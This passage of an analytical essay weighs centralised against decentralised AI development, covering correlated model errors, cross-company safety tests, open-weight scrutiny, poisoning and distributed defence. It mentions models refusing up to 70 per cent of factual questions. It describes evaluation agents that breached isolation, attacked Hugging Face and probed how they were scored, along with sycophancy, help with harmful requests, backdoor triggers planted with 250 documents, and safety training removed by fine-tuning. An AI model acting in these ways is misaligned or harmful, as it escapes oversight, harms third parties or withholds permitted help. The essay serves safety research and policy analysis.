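When developers share half of the risk, a careful monopolist does better than five rivals on both counts. The decentralist case therefore depends on rivals failing for different reasons and on the most successful developer determining the outcome.

So far "best shot" has been the better description, because when any one model has misbehaved, others could contain the damage. It is unclear whether this will last. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AI takes over, discussed Buterin's criticisms in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier even while AI was rapidly improving itself, and if at least one of them had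 an aligned system. He thought the second condition unlikely because he expected alignment work to set a company back by more than three months. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper on AI-enabled coups, replied that a takeover would require years of physical construction, so a rival six months behind could still matter. He took this as a reason to oppose a single project.

The best open-weight models are about four months behind, so they would miss Kokotajlo's limit but easily meet Davidson's. Meeting either limit doesn't help if all the leading systems are misaligned, and several misaligned superintelligences might even collude. Abram Demski, another participant, doubted that having more developers would be enough to help, because even hundreds of leading companies would still train their models with similar methods on similar data.

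### Shared blind spots

Demski's objection applies to checking as well as to building. Suppose that five reviewers each catch 30 per cent of the flaws in a model. If they work independently, a flaw escapes all five with probability 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent, so together they catch 83 per cent. Now suppose that half of all flaws are invisible to every reviewer. A reviewer who still catches 30 per cent of all flaws must catch 60 per cent of the visible half. Together the five catch nearly all of that half, or about 50 per cent of all flaws. This is still better than one reviewer, but adding more reviewers of the same kind could not raise the total above 50 per cent.

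Language models share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. But one of Google's models and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

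For decentralists, the most awkward result is that better models have more errors in common, even when different companies build them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a stricter measure. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on most questions by chance alone, so they counted only the excess:

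similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means two models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy would be. Among 130 models, each compared only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, similarity rose with accuracy.

This matters more because rivals would use AI to do much of the checking, as Naam proposes. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues asked nine AI judges to mark other models' written answers as right or wrong. The judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged that a small Qwen model had answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly and a Llama model from Meta 67 per cent. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and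 the small Qwen model 41 per cent.

Both studies used exam questions, and two models can share a misconception about chemistry without sharing an aim. The studies also don't show how large a universal blind spot is. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, or about 1.3 per cent. That is far smaller than the half in the example above, and some of those questions may have faulty answer keys. The blind spot could be much larger for misalignment, because nobody has an answer key for it. A flaw that every reviewer misses goes uncounted until it causes trouble.

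Developers might also pass faults to one another through training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues that raised this fear. They instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers, which never mentioned cats, sometimes began to prefer cats too. If a misaligned aim could travel the same way, companies that train on each other's outputs might inherit it without seeing anything wrong in the data.

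Two findings make subliminal learning less alarming for a field of rivals. Cloud and colleagues did not see the trait pass between models that started from different base models, so a company's own copies and successors are more exposed than a competitor's separately built system. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a model instead of all its weights. OpenAI's models showed the effect reliably, but the researchers concentrated on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. On present evidence, subliminal learning is a better argument against a single family of models than against several families.

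### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that they did this partly because companies do much of this testing in private and publish it late or never, which "creates opportunities for blind spots to emerge", a concern decentralists would recognise.

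Anthropic's researchers used a version of Claude to play the user in thousands of simulated conversations, and another Claude model to score the results. They found no model from Anthropic or OpenAI "egregiously misaligned". OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's best models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with harmful requests, including requests for advice on planning terrorist attacks, and often complied when simply asked. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, and in extreme cases models encouraged users who appeared delusional.

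OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model out of its safety training) less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, which avoided false statements but made the models less useful.

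It's less clear that either company learned much. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found "generally align with our own active research priorities", and gave more credit to unusual scenarios it had not emphasised itself, such as those on whistleblowing. The tests also came late, after customers had been using GPT-4o for more than a year. Anthropic had no access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it could not use tests that depend on it, and it left out o3-pro because its tools did not work with that model. Most findings concerned misuse and flattery, which ordinary users can also encounter, and the exercise could have missed a model that concealed its aims.

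Claude scored the conversations, usually without being told which model had produced them, and rated a competitor's model at least as highly as Anthropic's own. This counts against the worry about biased judges. The exercise shows that rivals can examine each other usefully and fairly when both agree to it, but not that they would catch a dangerous model before release, because neither company let the other see an unreleased model.

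### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack of July 2026 is a harder test, because an unreleased system did real damage and several organisations had a chance to notice. The sequence below comes from OpenAI's technical report and from coverage by Fortune and Axios.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
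| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible, and moves to contain them |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, publish reports |

The developer traced the attack to its own systems nine days after it began and four days after the victim disclosed it. The company under attack raised the alarm, rather than a rival laboratory or a government inspector. Any independent company with good records might have done the same, and such companies would still exist if the state licensed only one AI developer.

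Hugging Face reported that a Chinese open model helped where one of Anthropic's had failed, which makes the existence of rivals more important. If OpenAI had been the only permitted developer, Hugging Face would have had to seek advanced AI from the company whose agents were attacking it. A sole developer working closely with a government might also have been able to keep the incident secret. But it might have run its evaluations more carefully, since it would have had no competitor to keep up with. The reports don't show how much haste contributed to the incident.

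Once the intrusion was found, the agents' behaviour still had to be explained. METR established that the roughly 700 agents involved were among about 1,200 that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. A developer needs this kind of explanation to correct the behaviour, and Hugging Face could not have worked it out from its own logs. METR was able to because OpenAI let it investigate, but its report appeared more than six weeks after the attack.

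OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks with strong rivals close behind, which is some evidence against Bostrom's worry that competition leaves no room to stop. But the pause came after public embarrassment, and a serious alignment problem may require a much longer one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he called for industry coordination on the pace of progress and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Each company can interpret or abandon its own promise.

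Embedded evaluators could make up for two weaknesses of the earlier checks. Anthropic and OpenAI saw only each other's released models in 2025, and METR saw the records of the Hugging Face attack only afterwards. An evaluator inside the company could follow a model during training and raise the alarm before anybody outside was at risk. How much this would add depends on the evaluator's methods. In the earlier example, five reviewers who share a blind spot catch about 50 per cent of flaws. A sixth with the same blind spot would add only 0.3 percentage points, while one who used a different method and caught 30 per cent of the flaws that the others could not see would add 15. An evaluator who mostly reruns the developer's own tests would therefore be of little use, even if employed by an independent organization.

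The number of examiners need not match the number of developers. A single licensed developer could admit five evaluation teams with different methods, while five rival companies might all hire the same auditor. The first arrangement could well be better at detecting misalignment, and it would avoid the race between developers. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports this, since the most useful checks came from a victim and a non-profit, while the rivals' tests of each other mostly confirmed what the developers already knew.

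Decentralists can still answer that examiners inside a monopoly are easier to remove. Forethought similarly argues that any checks and balances a government might build into a single project would be a matter of policy rather than competitive survival, so whoever controlled the project could later reverse them. If a company with competitors expels its evaluators, those competitors can tell customers, regulators and potential recruits. An evaluator who resigns from the world's only developer cannot do the same work elsewhere, and the public has no other laboratory to ask whether the evaluator's complaint is sound.

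Forethought sketches two arrangements between the extremes. In the first, a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. This would reduce racing, but every company would build on the same base model and any faults it had. In the second, several developers could continue, but each would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable system. This would preserve separate families of models and slow the race between them. The central body would have the licensing power that decentralists fear, but it would not own the only advanced models, and the companies it refused would know enough to dispute its reasons in public.

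## The many-eyes argument, from open-source software to AI models

Developers can examine a rival's model only as far as its owner allows, but anyone can examine an open-weight model, and decentralists argue that this makes dangerous flaws easier to catch. Jeremy Howard applied the many-eyes argument for open-source software to AI when he predicted that experts across society would find more threats than a handful of employees. The original argument covers both finding and repairing flaws. AI models differ from ordinary software in both respects, but much more in how flaws are repaired.

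### What Linus's law requires

The programmer Eric Raymond gave the argument its best-known form in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his book *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. He was explaining how Linus Torvalds had built Linux, a free operating system, with volunteers across the internet. In the early 1990s Torvalds sometimes released a new version more than once a day, and he treated his users as fellow developers. Raymond concluded that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost any problem and somebody will find the fix obvious. He shortened this to "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and named it Linus's law. Torvalds corrected him on one detail, saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the person who understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

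Raymond argues that debuggers can work in parallel because each must talk to a coordinator but hardly at all to the others. They also differ in their tools and ways of thinking, so each new one raises the chance that someone's approach will suit the problem. Reviewers who think alike would not have this advantage, which is why shared blind spots among AI reviewers matter so much.

His main evidence was that Linux worked. He reasoned that if the law were false, such a complex system, changed by so many people, would have collapsed under hidden bugs. But Linux attracted far more volunteers than most projects do, so its success is a poor guide to software that few people read. The law protects users only if people can see the flaw, enough capable people look for it, and the repair reaches everyone who runs the software.

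### Why openness also helps attackers

Attackers can read open code too. Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), asked which side gains more. Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, started from a standard model of how testing improves software. Each bug i has its own rate Eᵢ at which random testing reveals it, so the chance that it is still hidden after t hours is

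e^(−Eᵢt)

Testers find the obvious bugs first and remove them. After a long period of testing, the bugs that remain cause failures at a combined rate of about

K / t

where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. When K is 1, software that testers have worked on for 10,000 hours will run for about 10,000 hours between failures. This slow improvement matches the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems, which an earlier researcher had studied in the 1980s.

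Now suppose the company hides the source code, making every bug seven times harder to find. Attackers slow down, but so do the testers. Their 10,000 hours find only as many bugs as 1,429 hours with the source would have, and enough bugs remain that someone with the source could find one about every 1,429 hours. An attacker without the source takes seven times as long, or 10,000 hours, which is the same time an attacker would need if the code had been open to everyone from the start.

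Many readers took Anderson's result to mean that open systems are no better than closed ones. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson (2005) noted that this misreading had caused consternation. He had shown only that the two are equal in an ideal case, and he thought the interesting question was what makes them unequal in practice.

Several of Anderson's examples favour openness. Companies often prefer to keep quiet about flaws. His team once gave a company nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the company spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. IBM tended to fix a mainframe bug the eighth time somebody reported it. He also wrote that the American government preferred to hear about flaws in some products first, so that police or intelligence agencies could exploit them for a while. Decentralists would expect an AI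 oversight authority that collected reports of flaws to face the same temptation.

Other examples favour attackers, regardless of who can read the code. Volunteers mostly fix what annoys them, while a hostile government can pay people to study a dull component that volunteers neglect. Rare bugs are an even greater problem. If a system has a million bugs, each of which a tester would meet only once in a billion hours, an attacker needs just one and will find it after about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find roughly 1,000 bugs, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is about one in a thousand.

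Closed software can also have an advantage if the company's testers have the source and attackers do not. Anderson thought this would rarely matter, because a product soon has tens of thousands of outside testers, who together do far more testing than a few dozen employees. The same is probably true of a popular chatbot, though much less so of a model that a company uses only internally.

### Heartbleed, xz and the evidence on reviewers

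The many-eyes argument depends on people actually examining the code, and the Heartbleed flaw shows what can happen when few do. Heartbleed was a mistake in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts the traffic of a large share of websites. One computer could send another a short message, state its length and ask for it back, but OpenSSL did not check the stated length. An attacker could therefore send a single letter, claim that it was about 64,000 characters long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. The flaw sat in public code for two years before researchers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently in 2014. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

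The fix was available immediately but reached users slowly. Nearly three years later, a scan by the search engine Shodan still found about 200,000 vulnerable services, even though their owners had good reason to update.

Someone deliberately hid a backdoor from the reviewers of XZ Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. Over about two years, a contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the tool and became one of its maintainers. In February 2024 this person added the backdoor, which would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected computers. Jia Tan disguised the harmful code as test data and put the script that activated it only in the packages that Linux distributors download, not in the public code repository. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in late March because logging in to a test computer took half a second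 longer than it should have. Most stable versions of Linux had not yet adopted the tool's new release.

Openness helped Freund trace the delay to its cause without anyone's permission. But he was not reviewing xz when he noticed the delay, and if the backdoor had run a little faster, it might have spread to servers around the world. The main lesson for AI is that reviewers can miss a flaw when part of what they need to see is unreadable or missing from the public copy.

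Studies of larger numbers of flaws give the law modest support at best. Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams (2009) examined the Linux kernel in a version of Red Hat's operating system. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times more likely to contain a security flaw than other files. This does not show that extra reviewers do harm, because complicated files need more changes, and people who edit code are not necessarily checking it. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006) studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system with a reputation for careful auditing. People reported flaws in its oldest code less and less often, as the many-eyes argument predicts, but those flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

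### What weights show and what they hide

Anderson's symmetry depends on attackers needing to find a flaw before it can do harm. That describes misuse well, but a misaligned model can cause damage without anyone first discovering its aim. Letting more people search for such aims would therefore help defenders much more than attackers. This is a good reason to want outside scrutiny of misalignment in particular, provided that outsiders can recognise a misaligned aim.

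People who inspect an open-weight model can understand less of it than Raymond's volunteers could of a program's source code. Programmers write source code as instructions, and an expert can point to the line where OpenSSL should have checked a length. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and no single number corresponds to an aim or a belief. Özcan and colleagues add that users also lack the training data and code they would need to rebuild a model from scratch.

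Weights are still very useful to researchers, who can use them to watch the model's internal activity, run it without the company's filters, or retrain it to see what it is capable of. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that companies regularly retire closed models, which prevents others from repeating an experiment, whereas a downloaded model stays available. They also explain that some research requires the training data too. A researcher has to compare the model with its data to learn whether it amplifies a bias in that data. Without the data, it is hard to tell whether a high test score reflects ability or whether the model saw the questions during training.

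Access to the inside of a model also changes what safety testers can conclude. Testers who can only type questions find a minimum for the harm a model can do, because a better question might draw out something worse. Testers who can modify the weights can better estimate the maximum. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that auditors of open models need full access to the weights and internal states. Concordia AI, Tse's AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the GLM family of open models.

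### 250 poisoned documents

Developers train models on enormous quantities of text from the public web, so anyone who can place text there may be able to tamper with a model. In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents that teach the model a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until it encounters a particular trigger phrase. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the attack impractical as models grew.

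Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and proportionally more data for the larger models. They wanted the trigger to make a model produce gibberish, so each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random word fragments. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a working backdoor.

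With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data, and the attack worked as well as it did on a small model trained on less than a twentieth as much clean text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests only after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

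A trigger is very hard for a crowd to find by trial and error. A trigger made of three particular words from a vocabulary of 50,000 would be one of 125 trillion possibilities. A million testers who each tried 1,000 a day would need about 340 years to try them all. A near miss would not help either, since the poisoned models mostly behaved normally when researchers used a similar-looking phrase. Defenders face much the same problem with Anderson's rare bugs, but an attacker who planted a trigger does not have to search for it.

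Someone with the training data could look for a strange phrase that recurs in a few hundred documents. But this may fail. Souly and colleagues cite an attack that teaches a model a secret response that never appears in the data. Publishing the weights lets outsiders look for traces of a backdoor inside the model, but Souly and colleagues list backdoor detection methods among the things that still need research. On present evidence, open data would help more against poisoning than open weights do.

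The experiment does not show that somebody could plant a dangerous aim in a frontier model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the largest model tested was small by current standards. Continued training on clean data weakened a second backdoor, one that made models switch from English to German. The researchers did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that companies carry out before release. The attack is evidence against the belief that publishing weights is enough to expose any flaws in them. It does not support secrecy, because closed models learn from much the same web and are also vulnerable.

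### What outsiders have found

Outside researchers have been most successful at finding weaknesses in safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to make a model's safety training hard to remove. Inventors often report that their defences withstand further training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attack these defences, the best last only several hundred training steps. Linus's law worked here as Raymond described, because people with different methods found what the designers had missed.

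Tse and colleagues report a similar result for "unlearning", a method meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers have recovered the knowledge after training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples, so the method had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Others found that fine-tuning for harmless purposes can weaken a model's safeguards without the user noticing.

Closed models share some of these weaknesses. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents. These outsiders found the weakness without access to the weights, but they relied on a service that OpenAI could have refused to offer.

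None of these findings concerns a hidden aim. Researchers could test safeguards by trying to break them, but when they look for hidden aims they still have no known answers to check their results against, so adding researchers would not necessarily help.

Fewer people can also examine open models than the number of downloads suggests. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes, and nobody examines most of them. Tse and colleagues observe that only well-resourced groups can run and modify the largest open models, because these need so much computing power and expertise. They mention this as a limit on criminals, but it limits university researchers too. Some major developers of open models add legal or technical obstacles to testing their safeguards, and Casper and colleagues note that these developers do not consistently promise to leave well-meaning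 researchers alone.

Developers publish little that would help outsiders decide where to look. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a few sentences. Only OpenAI reported having tested what its model, gpt-oss, could do after deliberate tampering. No developer mentioned training a model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or tracking modified copies. Companies may have done more than they documented, but reviewers have almost nothing to start from.

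### Repairing a model that people have already downloaded

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If evaluators had found the same faults in that model, OpenAI could have published a better one, but it could not have replaced the copies that people had already downloaded.

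Anderson's model illustrates this disadvantage. Suppose again that hiding a system makes flaws seven times harder to find, and that testers have put in 10,000 hours when the developer releases it. The public then tests it for another 90,000 hours. The figures below are the average times an attacker needs to find the next flaw, calculated from his formula with K equal to 1.

| System | At release | After 90,000 more hours of testing |
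|---|---|---|
| Open, and every copy receives the repairs | 10,000 hours | 100,000 hours |
| Closed, and testers cannot see inside either | 10,000 hours | 100,000 hours |
| Closed, and only testers can see inside | 70,000 hours | 700,000 hours |
| Open, and existing copies receive no repairs | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |

Open and closed systems are no longer equal when nobody can repair old copies. The bottom row is even too favourable, because testers publish what they find and attackers can read it. The row that favours closed systems most is also unrealistic, since a company whose own staff do all the testing can hide or neglect flaws.

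The comparison exaggerates the problem for some flaws. A company that runs an open model as its customer assistant wants to remove a backdoor or a misaligned aim, just as website owners wanted to fix Heartbleed. It may act slowly, but it will probably move to a corrected version, especially since new open models appear every few months and tend to be better. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack, however, will keep the version with the weakest safeguards, and releasing a safer version does not change the copies such users already have.

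Licences don't reliably prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although their licence forbade it. One skilled team can also strip out a model's safeguards and share the modified copy with people who could not have removed them themselves. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of open text models have already been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A fault in a popular base model can also pass into many products built on it, and Tse and colleagues note that a correction reaches each product only if its developer chooses to adopt it.

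Decentralists can reasonably answer that OpenAI corrected GPT-4o, a closed model, through the same channel that had sent the fault to everyone. A company, or an authority that controlled one, could use that channel to change what a model says about politics, and users would have no older copy to compare it with. People who hold the weights can keep a version they trust and repair it themselves, as Perplexity tried to do with the censorship in DeepSeek R1. The developer cannot change the copies they hold, which protects users who fear the developer more than they fear other users.

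### Marginal risk

A model that cannot be recalled may still be harmless if it doesn't help criminals do anything they couldn't do before. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models, web searches or older tools. They applied their six-step test to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Faking sexual images of real people |
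|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups and states | Individuals and online groups |
| Existing risk | Attackers already had automated tools | Photo editors and older AI tools already made such images |
| Existing defences | Layered security and rewards for reporting bugs | Platforms remove known images |
| Evidence of added risk | None that they knew of | Strong, since users can tune a model to depict a particular person |
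| Ease of new defences | Fairly good, since defenders can use the same models | Poor, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Main assumption | The balance between attack and defence will not change dramatically | People will go on misusing models already released |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low in the first case and considerable in the second. They also examined seven earlier studies of the dangers of open models and found six incomplete. The studies did not show on their own that open models made society less safe, though they were not necessarily wrong. The criticism was fair at the time and remains a useful check on alarming demonstrations, such as a chatbot repeating facts from an encyclopaedia.

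The verdicts are now dated. The verdict on software flaws depends on a stable balance between attack and defence, but AI systems have become much better at finding such flaws since February 2024. In 2026, Tse and colleagues still complain that most evaluations do not systematically compare open models with what is already available.

The test also has a weakness when people apply it to one release after another, because each new open model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. If ten successive releases each raised the chance of some disaster by 10 per cent of its current level, none would look alarming, but together they would multiply the chance by about 2.6. Tse and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework covers only known threats and has no way of weighing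 the added risk against the benefits of release.

Gomes applies marginal reasoning to the restrictions themselves, arguing that if governments limit access to open models without offering a supervised alternative, users will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unofficial copies, where nobody can monitor them. He cites an American case in which smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case shows that people evade controls, but not that the controls left more chips in unsupervised hands than there would otherwise have been, which his argument requires. His point is stronger for models that are already public, since a ban cannot remove existing copies but may stop law-abiding people from using them.

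### Letting people look before release

A developer can invite outsiders to examine a model while the developer can still correct it. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. Because the model could be used for harm as well as good, the company first gave it to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then opened wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This was a considerable change for Z.AI. Its 2025 documentation for GLM-4.5 had mentioned none of the safeguards that Casper and colleagues looked for. Z.AI has an interest in presenting its own practice as an example for others, but the sequence is still sensible.

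Before release, testers can look for flaws in the model itself, including signs of misalignment. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that it does. If they are right, the main reason to delay publication is misuse, and testing for misalignment during that delay adds almost no extra time.

Z.AI chose its partners, whereas Raymond's volunteers chose to take part. A developer that selects its own examiners can avoid those most likely to cause it trouble and withdraw access from a critic. Once the weights are public, nobody can control who examines the model. Decentralists could reasonably accept a delay in release if it had a fixed end and if examiners the developer did not select could publish their findings during it. If those examiners found something serious and the developer still insisted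 on releasing the weights, only a government could stop it, as under Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests.

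## Distributed defence as a programme

Any system of examining models will miss some dangerous ones, and people will misuse some that pass. The decentralists' fifth premise is that society can cope if it defends itself in many places, without a central authority that watches everyone or decides who may build AI. Vitalik Buterin's d/acc programme is the most developed version of this idea. He set it out in 2023 and added to it over the next two years, partly in answer to critics who thought powerful AI would arrive before the defences.

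### Mountains and free government

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin starts his argument from geography. Switzerland leaves a great deal of power to its cantons and decides major questions by referendum. He credits its survival partly to skilful politics and partly to mountains that make it hard to invade. Anarchist societies in Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia studied by the anthropologist James C. Scott, also kept their independence largely because of the terrain. The open Eurasian steppe made independence harder to keep. Buterin thinks places like Switzerland and the island states do best because they are easy to trade with but hard to conquer.

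In his 2025 follow-up, Buterin argues that where attack is easy, people fight until the strongest rules, or until somebody offers protection and then stays in charge for good, whereas easy defence lets a small community refuse to obey without first defeating its neighbours. He wants technology to make defence easy for everyone, as mountains did for the Swiss. He therefore disagrees with accelerationists who want to spread powerful tools without asking whether they help attackers. Their approach might avoid one particular dictator, he argues, but it leaves a constant danger of catastrophe or of a permanent protector.

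He also prefers defence because he thinks groups are bad at deciding whom to punish. He advised Gitcoin, a platform on which Ethereum users fund shared projects, and proposed letting donors pay to reduce a project's grant as well as to increase it. Many people hated the idea. Good defences make some of these decisions unnecessary. If the internet is secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers, and if vaccines arrive quickly, nobody has to hunt for people who spread a disease.

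The geographical evidence is suggestive at best. Afghanistan is mountainous and has rarely had free government, while the Netherlands is flat and has had it for a long time with the help of allies. Mountains protect a community from outside armies, but the threat that most worries Bostrom, a few people who can cause mass destruction, could come from inside any community.

### Four fields of defence

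Buterin divides defence between the physical world and the world of information, then splits each in two. Physical threats can be large, like a war, or microscopic, like a virus. In the world of information, he uses "cyber defence" for cases where reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is, such as a stolen password, and "information defence" for cases where they often can't, such as the spread of a disputed claim.

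| Field | One of Buterin's examples | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Satellite internet, such as Starlink in Ukraine | Loss of communications when an enemy damages the ordinary network |
| Biological | Better air filtering and ventilation in buildings | Airborne infection, with no need for compulsory measures |
| Cyber | Zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove that they are citizens of a country without revealing which citizens | Fake accounts, with no need for a central file of identities |
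| Information | Community Notes, which adds comments to social media posts when people across the political spectrum approve them | Falsehoods, with no need for an official censor |

He considers resilient infrastructure the most underrated kind of physical defence, ahead of anti-missile systems, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from the collapse of supply chains. In biology, he thinks combining several modest measures could cut the spread of airborne diseases ten- to twentyfold.

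Some of the examples are defensive but not decentralized. One company runs Starlink, and its owner, Elon Musk, has acknowledged refusing a Ukrainian request in 2022 to activate the service near Crimea. Musk also owns X, where Community Notes appears. A defence that depends on one owner can fail for everyone at once, so the programme's supporters have to consider who controls a protective technology as well as what it does.

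### Sheep and wolves

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) argued for more defence that makes hospitals, computers and lungs harder to attack, whoever the attacker is, and less that relies on finding dangerous people or AI systems before they act. He called the first approach "armor the sheep" and the second "hunt down all the wolves". Taken to its full extent, the second is Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon.

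He gives two reasons. First, only a hegemon could hunt wolves everywhere, because a state that polices threats inside other countries looks like a threat itself, and its rivals arm in response. Second, a powerful AI could subvert a central system of surveillance and enforcement and use it to attack, much as the Athens intruders turned police wiretapping equipment against the government. If the system is spread among many independent owners, an attacker has to defeat each of them.

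Buterin acknowledged the limit of this approach in 2023, when he wrote that "we certainly don't want a world where everyone has to wear literal body armor". An air filter in a ceiling protects people without their noticing, but body armour burdens them every day. A society that needed such armour against many threats might reasonably prefer to act against some attackers directly, and most countries already combine door locks with a police force. The programme therefore works best where protection is cheap and unobtrusive, and Buterin asks only that such protection make up a larger share of defence.

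Distributed defence also needs defenders who are not too far behind. Buterin thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead, so he considers hostility to open-weight models risky. But he does not think faster frontier progress is good merely because its results are open. Kokotajlo doubts that dispersed defences would hold against a misaligned superintelligence.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

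The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar policy from a much less alarming view of AI. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electricity and the internet and expects it to spread through society over decades. They favour resilience, which prepares society to withstand and recover from harm, over nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people have access to powerful AI.

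Decentralists object to nonproliferation partly because it is hard to enforce, since knowledge of how to build models is widespread and the cost of reaching any given ability keeps falling. They also think it makes society brittle, because if everyone depends on a few approved models, one flaw or theft affects everyone, and people who relied on keeping AI scarce may have few other defences. They would put the main defences close to the harm. A model that writes an email has no way to detect whether it is marketing or fraud, but a mail filter can check where it came from and a browser can block the false website it links to.

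A later essay from the same publisher, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, accepts that AI poses risks of misuse but points to what it has taken to control nuclear weapons, including an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That control was partly enforceable only because such weapons need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, that bottleneck does not exist.

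Advanced chips are a bottleneck for AI as uranium is for bombs, which weakens the comparison as an argument for resilience. Governments can currently find most large training runs. The better argument against relying on chips is that they limit training much more than copying. Each additional bomb needs its own uranium, but any number of people can use the same published weights.

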